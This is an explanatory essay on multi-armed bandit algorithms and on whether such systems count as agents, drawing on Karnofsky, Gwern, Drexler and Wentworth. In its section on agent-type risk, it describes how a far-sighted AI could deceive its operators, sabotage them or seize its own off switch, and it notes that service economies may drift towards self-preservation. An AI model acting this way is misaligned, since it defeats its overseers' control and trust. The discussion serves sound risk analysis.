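# Do Multi-Armed Bandits Count as Agents? How to Judge Agency in a Whole System

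## Multi-armed bandits and the meanings of "agent"

A multi-armed bandit is a problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose average rewards are unknown and can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines that look alike but pay out at different rates, and she has to find the good ones while spending her own money. People also use the name loosely for the algorithms that solve the problem. Websites run these algorithms to pick advertisements, headlines and page layouts. One widely used algorithm dates from 1933, when Thompson proposed it for dividing patients between two treatments in clinical trials, though researchers then largely ignored it for decades.

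In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, a bandit algorithm counts as an agent. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call the learner "the agent" from the first example of *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* onwards, and the main class in bayesianbandits, a bandit software library, is named Agent. Writers on the dangers of advanced AI use the same word for a system that might pursue a goal against the wishes of the people running it and escape their control. A program that picks headlines is unlikely to do that. Even so, some of these writers take the usefulness of bandits and similar techniques as evidence that useful AI tends towards agency, while others answer that small agent-like parts do not make the whole system an agent. Judging between them requires knowing what a bandit algorithm does and which of several meanings of "agent"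 it satisfies.

### Arms, rewards and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version with K options, called "arms", and T rounds. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have given. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, and each reward is an independent draw from it. For a news site choosing which headline to show, each candidate headline is an arm, each visitor is a round, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.

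Headline testing on Yahoo's front page shows why a site might use a bandit algorithm, which moves traffic towards the better headlines while the test is still running. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes Yahoo's practice at the time. For the first hour after publication, the site split traffic evenly among the editors' headlines, then showed everyone the winner. News gets much of its traffic early, and that first hour held 24.36% of all impressions. With three headlines, two thirds of those impressions, or about 16% of the total, would go to headlines other than the best. The first hour's results were also unreliable, since the winners' click rates afterwards differed from their test rates by 12% on average.

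It is hard to decide how fast to do this. Showing the headline with the best record so far earns clicks now (exploitation). Showing another one may lose a click but improves the estimate of how good that headline is (exploration). An algorithm that never explores can settle permanently on a poor headline, but if it never stops exploring, it keeps losing clicks to gather information it no longer needs.

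The usual measure of how well an algorithm handles this is regret, the reward it loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If M is the average reward of the best arm, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the true averages of the arms chosen in each round, then

R(T) = T × M − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T).

Suppose two headlines have true click rates of 0.60 and 0.50 (unrealistically high for a news site, but easy to calculate with), and the algorithm has shown the worse one 20 times out of 100. Its regret is 20 × 0.10, or 2 clicks. In the long run, the important measure is how regret grows with T. If an algorithm keeps choosing a worse arm at a constant rate, its regret is proportional to T. A good algorithm chooses worse arms less and less often, so its regret per round falls towards zero.

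### Three algorithms

The simplest rule is the greedy one, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far. Russo and colleagues simulated it ten thousand times on three arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and it often failed to find the best one. If the 0.7 arm happens to pay out on its first two pulls, its estimate rises above the starting estimate of 0.5 for the two untried arms. The algorithm keeps pulling that arm as its estimate settles near 0.7, and never tries the two better ones.

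Epsilon-greedy fixes this by picking an arm at random with a small probability ε and taking the greedy choice otherwise. If ε stays at 0.1 and there are two arms, at least 5% of all pulls go to the worse arm, however clear the evidence against it. Shrinking ε over time helps, and Slivkins gives a schedule, with ε falling roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of rounds, under which regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T to the power 2/3. But the amount of exploration still doesn't depend on the rewards. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) notes that a fixed ε tuned for T rounds does no better on easy problems, where one arm is plainly best, than on hard ones.

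UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed, explores where the evidence is thin. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". After pulling every arm once, the algorithm gives each arm an index, the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and pulls the arm with the highest index. In the form that Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, presents, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of pulls so far and n is how many of them went to that arm. Here is one such choice after 100 pulls:

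| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 | √(2 ln 100 / 80) ≈ 0.34 | 0.94 |
| B | 20 | 0.50 | √(2 ln 100 / 20) ≈ 0.68 | 1.18 |

UCB1 pulls B, although A has the higher average so far. After 80 pulls, the estimate of A's average reward is fairly good, but B has been pulled only 20 times and might still turn out to be the better arm. Each further pull of B shrinks its bonus. If B's average stayed at exactly 0.50, the algorithm would pull it 29 times in a row before A's index was higher again.

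The bonus is wide enough that, with high probability, every arm's true average lies within that distance of its observed average, so an arm's index is an optimistic but plausible estimate of its true average. If the algorithm picks a bad arm, that arm's index must be at least as high as the best arm's index, which is at least the best arm's true average. The bad arm's true average can therefore fall short of the best by at most twice its own bonus. The bonus shrinks each time the arm is pulled, so a clearly bad arm soon stops meeting this condition. Slivkins uses a version of the bonus with the total number of rounds T in place of the pulls so far. His limit on the pulls of a bad arm works out to 8 ln T divided by the square of its shortfall. For a shortfall of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 pulls, or roughly 1% of the total. Regret therefore grows with the logarithm of the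 number of rounds. This is the result of Auer and colleagues that *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) reproduces.

Thompson sampling, the method from 1933, uses random draws in place of a bonus. For each arm, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible success rates, starting with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. In each round it draws one rate per arm from these distributions, pulls the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms. The first two have had a thousand pulls each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five pulls and two successes. Thompson sampling pulls the first arm with a probability of about 0.82, the third with about 0.18, and the second almost never. These are also the probabilities, given the evidence, that each arm is the best. When epsilon-greedy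 explores the two trailing arms, it would waste half of those pulls on the second, which has almost no chance of being the best.

Mao and colleagues adapted this method for Yahoo. Their version collects clicks in batches, updates the distributions every five minutes and stops after 48 hours, by which time nearly all articles have had most of their readers. In a simulation, it produced 3.69% more clicks than the one-hour test. The simulation took its traffic and click rates from Yahoo's records and used a random number generator in place of readers' decisions.

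The mechanism behind all of this is simple. With three headlines, the Yahoo algorithm stores everything it has learned in six numbers, the counts of clicks and non-clicks for each headline. Engineers chose what counts as a reward, how often to update and when to stop, and editors wrote the headlines.

### Contexts, and what a bandit leaves out

A plain bandit looks for one best arm for everybody. Often there is none, because the headline that works for readers in one city fails in another. A contextual bandit sees some information before each choice, such as the reader's location or device, and learns a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. The simplest way to build one is to run a separate copy of UCB1 for every context. *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016) notes that regret under this approach stays logarithmic in time but grows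 in proportion to the number of contexts, because nothing learned in one context carries over to the others. More refined methods assume some structure, for example that the reward is a linear function of the context, so that the algorithm can use each reader's response to help predict the next reader's.

Even contextual bandit models assume that an algorithm's actions do not change the situations it will meet later, whereas in full reinforcement learning actions can change the state of the environment. In Slivkins's example of a shop that experiments with prices, each customer buys or does not buy and then leaves forever, and the next customer arrives regardless. In chess, by contrast, a move that wins a pawn can lose the game. A reinforcement learning algorithm therefore has to work out how much a move contributed to what happens twenty moves later, which a bandit algorithm does not have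 to do.

The textbook section *Agent Design Space* uses "greedy or myopic" for a system that looks only one step ahead. The purely greedy bandit rule fits this description, but UCB1 and Thompson sampling give up some reward now to make better choices later, and the aim of minimising regret is to do well over many rounds. However, the only later benefit these two algorithms account for is information. Neither computes how showing a headline today might change who visits the site tomorrow, and neither has anywhere to store such a prediction.

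The assumption that the algorithm's choices don't affect its later rewards can fail in practice. For example, readers who see enough misleading headlines may stop visiting. The algorithm would then register only a fall in click rates, with no way to trace it to its earlier choices.

### Three uses of the word

In the broadest sense, the textbook one, an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts in it. *Agent Design Space* describes agents ranging from thermostats to companies, and works through the thermostat as an example, with two internal states (heating and off) and three states of the room. A bandit algorithm easily qualifies because it receives rewards and picks arms. Unlike the thermostat, it also learns. Calling something an agent in this sense describes how it connects to its surroundings, with an input, an output and a loop between them. It doesn't specify how the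 thing works inside or how far ahead it looks, and the textbook treats the planning horizon as a separate dimension on which agents differ.

Karnofsky (2012) uses "agent" more narrowly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was criticising a charity, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute had neglected a distinction between tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then presents the result in a form that people can understand and use, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and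 displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. Nothing in its operation would lead it to trick the driver, because no step in the program instructs it to bring anything about.

By this test the headline bandit is an agent. Both programs put something on a screen, but Google Maps shows a recommendation to the person who will decide. The bandit shows the headline itself to a reader who doesn't know about the alternatives, and displaying it is the bandit's action. A tool built on the same calculation would show an editor the estimated click rates and wait for a decision. Karnofsky's tool also takes its data as given and, if more would help, suggests to its users how to collect it. A bandit collects its own data, and some of its choices make sense only as a way of doing so.

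Karnofsky thought that in nearly all modern software the programmer can separate the calculating from the acting, and he expected AGI to work as a tool by default. But the same separation makes it just as easy to turn a tool into an agent. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a discussion eleven years later, one commenter credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but observed that developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Turning the headline bandit from a tool into an agent takes about one line of code, so this sense of "agent" requires very little.

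The sense of "agent" that matters for AI risk is much more demanding. In this sense, an agent is a system that pursues goals in the wider world and chooses whatever means will serve them, including means its designers never thought of. Karnofsky's summary of the institute's fears centres on such an agent, an AGI that sets out to maximise a utility function (a score for how good each outcome is) and is so capable that it can reshape the world to that end and people cannot stop it.

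Writers constantly mix the three uses. *Tool AI*, a short entry on LessWrong, the website where much of this debate took place, contrasts a tool with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior", which combines carrying out an action with seeking a goal. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists bandits among the kinds of agency. Philosophers also complain that the field's vocabulary is unclear. *Should machines be tools or tool-users?* lists "agent" among many terms with unclear meanings, many of which AI researchers took from talk about conscious human beings.

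A deployed bandit is therefore an agent in the textbook sense and in Karnofsky's. The dispute is over whether it is an agent in the sense that matters for risk, or is evidence that larger systems will be. One can make a limited case for the bandit's agency, since it increases clicks by selecting actions according to their results, and if an editor adds a better headline, it will shift towards that one without being told to. The case against is that it can only choose among a few headlines, and its six numbers represent nothing about readers, editors or the site, so it has no wider world to have goals about.

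### Long-term goals and agent-type risk

Agent-type risk is the risk of harm from a system that pursues a goal against its operators' wishes, for instance by deceiving them, manipulating people or gaining resources. It does not include ordinary malfunctions. If the headline program crashes and the front page goes blank, or a bug makes it count clicks twice, the harm does not come from pursuing a goal. In an agent-type failure, the system pursues its goal competently, and the harm comes from the goal itself or the means used to achieve it.

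The worry is mainly about long-term goals, and it applies even if those goals are harmless. Money, computing power, freedom from interference and staying switched on are useful for almost any purpose, so a system that plans far enough ahead may seek them whatever its final goal is. The literature calls these tendencies instrumental drives. The planning horizon matters because acting on these drives usually has drawbacks at first and benefits later.

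A toy calculation shows the effect of looking further ahead. Suppose a system can either collect a reward of 1 every round, or spend the first round acquiring a resource, earning nothing, and then collect 2 every round. If only the present round counts, collecting wins by 1 to 0. Over two rounds the options tie. Over three, acquiring the resource wins by 4 to 3, and over ten by 18 to 10. If the rounds continue indefinitely and each counts for a fraction g as much as the one before, acquiring the resource wins when g exceeds one half. The system's goal is the same in all these cases, and only the weight it gives to the future changes. If the resource is control over its own off switch, or the trust of an operator who would object to its plan, a system that gives the future enough weight can earn more through sabotage or deceit.

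The argument depends on two conditions, and people dispute them. The system must be able to take an action with lasting effects of this kind, and it must have some way of connecting that action with the later gain, either by planning or because its training rewarded behaviour that happened to have such effects. The bandit model rules out the first condition by construction, because no arm improves the payoff of any other and there is nothing to acquire except information. For more capable systems, the dispute is largely over whether they will have goals of this sort at all. Karnofsky objected that the institute's writings simply assumed that a central utility function would drive an AGI. One example was a 2008 paper by Omohundro, which people often cited to him as the argument for such drives, and which in his view took for granted that the machine would be an agent.

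### The case for saying "policy"

One remedy is to avoid the word "agent" until there is evidence that it fits. An alignment researcher with a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory has proposed this for trained neural networks, and the proposal applies to bandits with little change. (Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend.) After training, the network and the procedure for sampling its outputs together map observations to probabilities over actions. Such a mapping is already called a "policy" in the field, and people can use that term without assuming anything about what happens inside the network. On this view, calling the network an agent before examining it presumes a conclusion that still needs evidence.

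The proposal rests on a historical claim that researchers were calling such systems agents by 1995, well before modern deep learning, and did not choose the word because they had found that reinforcement learning produces planners with goals. The word is therefore not evidence that it does, though there may be other evidence. The same researcher leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning can combine a network's existing abilities to pursue goals, but thinks this has to be established by experiment and that most of the usual arguments for it are weak.

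Other researchers were only partly persuaded. One preferred to keep the standard word "agent" and correct the intuitions that come with it, since changing a whole field's vocabulary takes a lot of effort and a sentence such as "an RL agent isn't necessarily planning ahead" is enough. "Policy" is also ambiguous. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, has a part called the policy network, but it picks its moves by searching through possible continuations, and the network is only one part of that search. It is not obvious whether "policy" should refer to the network or to the whole search.

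The bandit literature also uses "policy" in different senses. Cesa-Bianchi calls the whole of UCB1 a policy, while Slivkins uses the word for what a contextual bandit is trying to learn. In the bayesianbandits library, a policy is the selection rule, such as Thompson sampling, that a programmer plugs into an Agent. These differences affect what is being judged, because an algorithm that is still learning responds to rewards in a way that a frozen policy does not. Yahoo's design combines the two, since its distributions stay fixed within each five-minute batch and it learns only when the batch closes.

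A policy is a mathematical function, and it does nothing until it is run. If anything here is an agent, it is the running system, which consists of the policy, the server that calls it to choose a headline, the page that shows the headline to a reader, and the log that feeds the reader's clicks back to the policy.

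## The argument that agent-like parts do not make a whole system an agent

A news site's software makes many choices besides which headline to show. One program may pick which old articles to train on, and another how much computing time to give each page. Gwern counts all these choices as some kind of agency, and argues that systems become more capable as they acquire more of it. Critics reply that a system can contain any number of parts that make choices without the whole system pursuing anything in the world.

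### Gwern's levels of action

Gwern sorts the choices by where they occur in the building and running of a neural network:

| Where the choice occurs | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| During a computation | Which parts of the input to work on, and for how long | An attention mechanism gives most weight to the words that matter for the next word of a translation |
| During training | Which examples to learn from, and how far to adjust after each batch | Practising more on examples that the network gets wrong |
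| In collecting data | Which new examples to ask for | Requesting a label for the photograph the network is least sure about |
| In design | The learning rate, the number of layers and other settings, known as hyperparameters | One network proposes designs for another |
| In the outside world | Which action to try next | Bandits, adaptive experiments, a Go program playing against itself |

A program that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. In one toy result that Gwern cites, the number needed to get the error rate down to e falls from the order of 1/e to the order of log(1/e). Suppose the right answer is "no" below some unknown point between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it, and the program has to locate that point to within 0.001. It needs on the order of a thousand answers if they come from random points. If it can choose, it checks the midpoint, discards the half that cannot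 contain the unknown point, and repeats, which narrows the interval to 1/1024 after ten checks.

Gwern also gives a general argument and calls it a trivial proof. An agent can always choose only to report its answers, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. It can therefore do everything a tool can do, and more. Its best option is at least as good as the tool's, and better where acting helps. Gwern adds that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough for exploration to be worthwhile.

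This is correct about the best available option, but a learning system has to find that option, and a larger set is harder to search. A commenter called Eli made a related point under Alexander's *Book Review* (2019), a blog post about a report on the future of AI. Eli argued that calculating what to expect from a sequence of actions is in general exponentially harder than for a single action. With ten options at each step, there are ten possibilities to compare for one choice and a million for six in a row. Eli gave this as a reason why reinforcement learning had not worked and might never work. That view now looks wrong, but longer sequences do require more computation.

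The gains may also run out early. In one of Gwern's examples, from queueing theory, joining the shorter of two randomly picked queues, instead of picking one at random, gives almost all of the available improvement in the longest waits, and looking at three or more adds little. The superset argument doesn't establish how much each further level of choice will add, or whether the gains continue up to a system with goals of its own.

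Gwern also does not treat all systems that make choices as equally agentic. In Montezuma's Revenge, an old video game that researchers use to test exploration, the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. If a reward takes 20 correct moves in a row, with four options each time, random play finds it about once in a trillion attempts. An epsilon-greedy program, which explores at random, "might as well not be an agent" in such a game, compared with a program that seeks out unfamiliar situations. By this standard, agency depends on how well a system's beliefs direct its exploration. UCB1 explores more intelligently than epsilon-greedy, so it would count as more of an agent, though both only pick arms.

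### The reply

The most direct reply to Gwern is another comment on Alexander's review. Reasoner, the pseudonymous commenter who wrote it, called bandit techniques narrow AI and granted that there might be "a tiny little thing" somewhere in a system that resembles an agent. What interested Reasoner was whether the system behaves like an agent "at the macro level". In steps, the reasoning is:

1. Mechanisms such as attention, data selection and bandits choose within small problems, which are internal to the system or local to one task.
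2. A part can have a property that the whole lacks.
3. So the use of these mechanisms does not show that the whole system pursues goals in the world.

Reasoner did not argue for the premises at length. Much of the support for them comes from the report Alexander was reviewing, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). It proposed that AI could reach and surpass human ability as a large collection of services, each built for a task. Some of these services would build new ones, so together they could do whatever a single all-purpose agent could do. A summary by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". A translation service may need to know a good deal about history and engineering, but its task is only to translate the sentence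 it is given, and making the service more intelligent does not extend that task.

Drexler's chapter on reinforcement learning distinguishes the developers, the training system and the trained agent, which people tend to confuse. The training system runs copies of an agent in some environment, records the results and adjusts the program that controls the agent. The rewards guide these adjustments. The training system doesn't collect them, and running the agents is a cost to its owners. Drexler points to work at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, on training agents to play many Atari games. The researchers could not simply scale and add up the scores from different games, as they could with amounts of a single good, and had to keep adjusting the scores to make them useful for learning.

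Drexler adds that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent. It can also produce an attention mechanism for a vision network, or a network design. He and Gwern cite some of the same experiments, including one from 2016 in which Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning to design neural networks. Gwern sees this as agency at the level of design, while Drexler sees it as a case of reinforcement learning whose product is not an agent. Both descriptions fit, because Gwern is describing the search process, which tried out designs and kept the successful ones, and Drexler is describing the finished image network, which only labels images, however it was designed.

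This separation works well for attention mechanisms and network design, but it doesn't work for bandits, because it requires the learning to be over, or to happen somewhere else, by the time the system is in use. Shah objected that people who worry about reinforcement learning agents are typically thinking of ones that learn or plan while in use. A headline bandit learns in use, and the program that updates the click counts also picks the headlines. Drexler himself says that the levels can be collapsed. For bandits, then, the reply has to rely on the claim that their problems are small.

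### How far a small chooser reaches

That claim is true of the top of Gwern's table and becomes less true further down. An attention mechanism passes its result to the next layer of the same network. A network that searches the web for useful training pictures, another of Gwern's examples, sends requests to other people's computers. A headline bandit changes what thousands of people read. The Go program in the last row is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. That second stage trained a major part of the program, the networks that chose its moves, to win. AlphaGo as a whole therefore pursues a goal, although that goal concerns only the game of Go.

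The size of the choosing mechanism matters less than Reasoner's "tiny little thing" suggests. Another commenter on Alexander's review describes a thought experiment by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. A computer has an internet connection, unlimited processing power and a perfect model of the world. It goes through every message it could send over the next year, predicts how many stamps its owner would have at the end, and sends the one that leads to the most stamps. The commenter reckons the program would take about five lines of code and that it feels wrong to call it an agent, but running it would be disastrous. Its choosing step is simpler than UCB1's, because it picks the largest number on a list without adding a bonus for uncertainty. All the danger comes from what the numbers measure and what the chosen message can do.

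The same copy of UCB1 could choose between three headlines or between three business strategies that a planning program had drawn up. Its code and regret bound would be the same in both cases, but in the second its choice would commit a whole company to a strategy.

Parts and wholes can have different properties, as when small bricks make a large wall. But some properties do pass from a part to the whole, depending on how the part is connected. A car goes where its driver wants because the driver controls the steering wheel. A passenger asleep in the back is also an agent inside the car, but the passenger's wishes don't affect where it goes. To find out whether a chooser's aims become the aims of the system, we have to know what the chooser controls.

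### Three services and three plans

Drexler makes the stronger claim that a collection of services need not act as one rational agent, even if every service in it is perfectly rational. The standard of rationality here comes from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a chooser's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, it acts as though it were maximising the average value of some utility function. The two conditions that matter most for groups are that the chooser can rank any two options (or is indifferent between them) and that its rankings do not run in a circle.

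Suppose a news site has three services that rate plans for redesigning the front page. Service A predicts clicks, B predicts reading time and C predicts subscriptions. Each gives its favourite plan a 1 and its least favourite a 0:

| Service | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Each service has a consistent ranking: X-Y-Z for A, Y-Z-X for B and Z-X-Y for C. If they vote on pairs of plans, A and C prefer X to Y, A and B prefer Y to Z, and B and C prefer Z to X. No utility function can represent these cyclic majority preferences, because X would have to score higher than Y, Y higher than Z, and Z higher than X.

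The site's final choice depends on the order in which it compares the options. If it puts X against Y and then the winner against Z, it ends up with Z. If it starts with Y against Z, it ends up with X, and if it starts with Z against X, it ends up with Y. An outsider could also exploit the site by charging a small fee for each switch the majority prefers. Starting from Z, the site would pay to move to Y, then to X, then back to Z, losing three fees and gaining nothing. So a system like this isn't pursuing any one plan, even though each of its parts is.

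The example shows that rational parts can form an irrational whole, but not that they usually do. The circle comes from majority voting. If the site adds up the scores instead, Y wins with 1.8, and the three plans have a consistent order, Y-Z-X. Recommendation systems often work in roughly this way, by adding weighted predictions of clicks, reading time and other measures. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if the members and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The theorem assumes that the group is already rational, so it gives no reason to expect that a given collection of services will be. But it does describe how to build a rational group, which the news site could do by choosing three weights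 and adding the three weighted scores.

### Committees that cannot agree on a goal

A group can also act coherently without having a utility function. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee in which each member has a utility function and the committee approves a change only if no member's utility falls. In his example, one member of a two-person committee prefers pepperoni pizza and the other prefers mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap the pepperoni for a mushroom pizza with a little extra cheese, while the pepperoni member would still veto that swap.

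Under this rule, the news site's three services would never change plans. Each of the six possible switches lowers somebody's score, so the site would keep whichever plan it started with. Unlike the majority, though, the committee can't be led round in a circle and charged for it. Every change it accepts leaves all its members at least as well off as before, so no series of changes can bring it back to its starting point minus the fees. (The members in Wentworth's model can be a way of describing a system's preferences, and need not be actual components.)

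So the same three services can cycle through the options, settle on Y or stay where they are, depending entirely on the rule that combines their scores, and the rationality of each service has very little effect on the outcome.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth argued that veto committees tend to become utility maximisers. This revised his first essay, which held that a market of utility-maximising traders could not be exploited but was not itself a utility maximiser, because its preferences depended on its history. A committee whose members veto every loss can miss gains. Suppose it has a plain mushroom pizza and could swap it for pepperoni, then swap the pepperoni for mushroom with extra cheese. Both members would prefer the final pizza to the one they have, but the mushroom member vetoes the first swap. They would do better if they could commit in advance to both swaps. As members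 make more such agreements, the committee behaves more as if it had a single utility function.

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker expects a market of competent traders to take guaranteed gains. The other answers that "aggregate systems of agents do not in general act like an agent", and that many more real systems avoid being exploited than take every guaranteed gain. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that Wentworth had considered only committees that judge each swap by itself. The pizza case supports this objection, because a committee that looked one step ahead could accept both swaps and still have no opinion on whether pepperoni is better than mushroom.

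For software services, the argument depends largely on whether they can make such agreements. Drexler points out that a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to another system's purpose. A headline bandit adapts to clicks but cannot negotiate. More capable services might be able to do both, so the conclusion about simple components may not apply to them.

Having a utility function is no sign of dangerous goals, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are easy to meet. Drexler notes that a program that never does anything satisfies them, as does one that values all outcomes equally. A system without a utility function may still be unsafe, because its parts can agree on some choices. Services A, B and C disagree about the redesign, but all three might predict more accurately with more computing power. They would then vote unanimously to buy more servers, and their circular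 preferences about the redesign wouldn't affect the result.

Drexler expects a similar pattern in an economy of AI services. Developers keep useful software and scrap the rest, and useful services attract resources, so the economy as a whole would tend towards self-preservation and growth without any part of it planning to. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements like a plant's growth towards light, and thinks that treating them as the will of a superintelligent agent would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show how strong the tendencies would be. Drexler also concedes that agents could emerge unintentionally from collections of services, and calls this a real concern because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler systems.

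### Whether the choices stay local

Gwern argues that choices inside an algorithm can't be kept apart from the world, because there is "no hard Cartesian boundary" between an algorithm and its environment. There are only layers, and the more of them an algorithm can model and control, the more it can do. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, only displays routes, but drivers follow them. If each driver takes the route that is quickest for one car, the drivers can make traffic worse for everybody. The program's answers therefore change the traffic it later has to predict.

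A commenter on Alexander's review, BlindKungFuMaster, describes how this kind of feedback could affect a system that only makes forecasts. A climate model predicts 10 degrees of warming, people take countermeasures, and the warming doesn't happen. The model learns from its error and next time predicts 5 degrees. People prevent 5 degrees of warming, and the other 5 happen as forecast. If countermeasures always match a forecast of f degrees, the actual warming is 10 − f, so the forecast is accurate only when f is 5. Training for accuracy has then produced a forecast that leads people to prevent only half of the warming. Another commenter blamed the model's operators for not specifying whether its forecasts should allow for people's reactions, and added that this could happen without any superintelligence. The criticism of the operators is fair, but if the problem doesn't require superintelligence,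 quite ordinary systems could have it.

Still, a system can affect the world without choosing its actions for the sake of that effect. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in the subject, made this point in the same discussion. A myopic system can receive feedback from the world and influence it without choosing its actions to get better feedback later. The headline bandit is such a system. Krueger also thought that agency might emerge in systems that nobody had designed as agents, though in 2019 he considered this only a hypothetical, if an extremely important one.

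Gwern's point about layers makes the word "local" less reassuring, because a program that only ranks routes can still redirect a city's traffic. But the point doesn't show that the program ranks routes in order to redirect traffic.

Alexander raises a more basic doubt about whether agency can be separated from thinking at all. People and animals direct their attention even in simple perception, and people also decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to tackle first. In 2019 he wrote that AI had so far solved hard problems without doing this in an agentic way, and he wondered whether that could continue forever. It has not continued, because systems built on language models now decide which searches to run and which documents to open before they answer a question. The whole system makes these decisions, so an argument about tiny parts doesn't cover them.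 The decisions can still serve a limited task, such as answering that one question, which is all Drexler requires of a service. But they suggest that on harder problems, the whole system makes more of the choices.

### What a bandit inside a system is evidence of

The reply to Gwern shows that having an agent-like part doesn't necessarily make a whole system agent-like. It can't show that a particular system is not an agent, because a whole may differ from its parts in one case and match them in another. It also leaves open whether parts that are not agents could together form one. Wei Dai suggested this might happen if someone connected a service that makes plans to another that carries them out.

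Gwern's own case rests less on that inference than on extrapolation. Letting systems choose has helped with attention, training data, network design and experiments, so it will probably help at the level of the whole system, where people also have economic reasons to want it. Anyone who rejects this has to explain why the whole system is different. Drexler's explanation is that practical tasks have natural limits, so a system can do them well without goals that extend beyond them. Reasoner's is that reinforcement learning works well when there is a good simulation of the world to practise in, which most problems lack. Shah answered part of Gwern's argument by noting that separate services could improve one another's thinking, so a collection of them would get the same benefit without becoming a single agent. But he also expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services, and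 on that point he agreed with Gwern rather than Drexler.

Even if finding a bandit in a system proves nothing about the whole system, it could still be weak evidence that the system pursues goals in the world. Its strength depends on how much more common bandits are in systems that pursue such goals than in systems that don't. Suppose that 90% of the systems that pursue them contain a bandit or something similar, and so do 45% of those that don't. Finding one then doubles the odds that the system pursues such goals. If the figure is 90% for both, finding one doesn't change the odds. Gwern's claim that these methods help almost everywhere makes similar figures more likely, because a method that improves every kind of system will turn up in every kind.

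## Deciding what counts as the system being judged

Gwern's critics distinguish a component from the whole system, but a bandit on a news site belongs to several larger systems. It is part of a program that learns from clicks, the program is part of a process in which engineers retune it, and that process is part of a company. Judging agency therefore starts with drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. The verdict can change with the boundary, so two people who disagree about whether "the recommender" is an agent may be judging different systems.

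### Four boundaries around one bandit

A news site might use a contextual bandit such as LinUCB to choose the top article on its home page. For each article, LinUCB stores coefficients that predict how likely a reader with given features is to click. Like UCB1, it adds a bonus for uncertainty, and it shows the article with the highest total. The bonus is larger for readers unlike those who have already seen the article. LinUCB then updates the chosen article's coefficients according to whether the reader clicked. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested LinUCB on records of over 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, and it gained 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored readers' features.

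Suppose also that the people around the algorithm work as they do at The New York Times, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Editors control which articles are eligible and can pin a story to the top. Together with data scientists, they set an exposure minimum, the number of times the site must show each story before the algorithm takes over. There are at least four places to draw the boundary:

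| Boundary | Observations | Actions | Candidate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The selection rule alone | The reader's features, the eligible articles, the current coefficients | Picks an article | Showing the article with the highest total |
| (b) The rule and its learning process | The reader's features, the eligible articles, clicks | Picks an article, partly to learn from the result | As many clicks as possible |
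| (c) The above, plus the engineers and metrics that retune it | Also test results, return visits, editors' complaints | Also changes the exposure minimum, the bonus or the definition of reward | Engagement, balanced against exposure for important stories |
| (d) The company | Also revenue, subscriptions, competitors' products | Also hires reporters, sets prices, launches products | Profit, reputation, informing the public |

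A reader's click is an observation for (b) but not for (a), because the selection rule never receives the click. The rule only uses different coefficients the next time it runs.

Moving the boundary can also change how we explain the same behaviour. Suppose 5% of readers click on the most popular article and 2% click on a report about the city budget. With an exposure minimum of 10,000, the site gives up about 300 clicks to show the budget report. The minimum is an outside constraint on a system that seeks clicks if we draw the boundary at (b), but at (c) it is the system's own choice, and evidence that the system has a goal besides clicks. The Times team found that higher minimums can reduce overall engagement. It uses A/B tests to find a balance, comparing versions of the page on different groups of readers.

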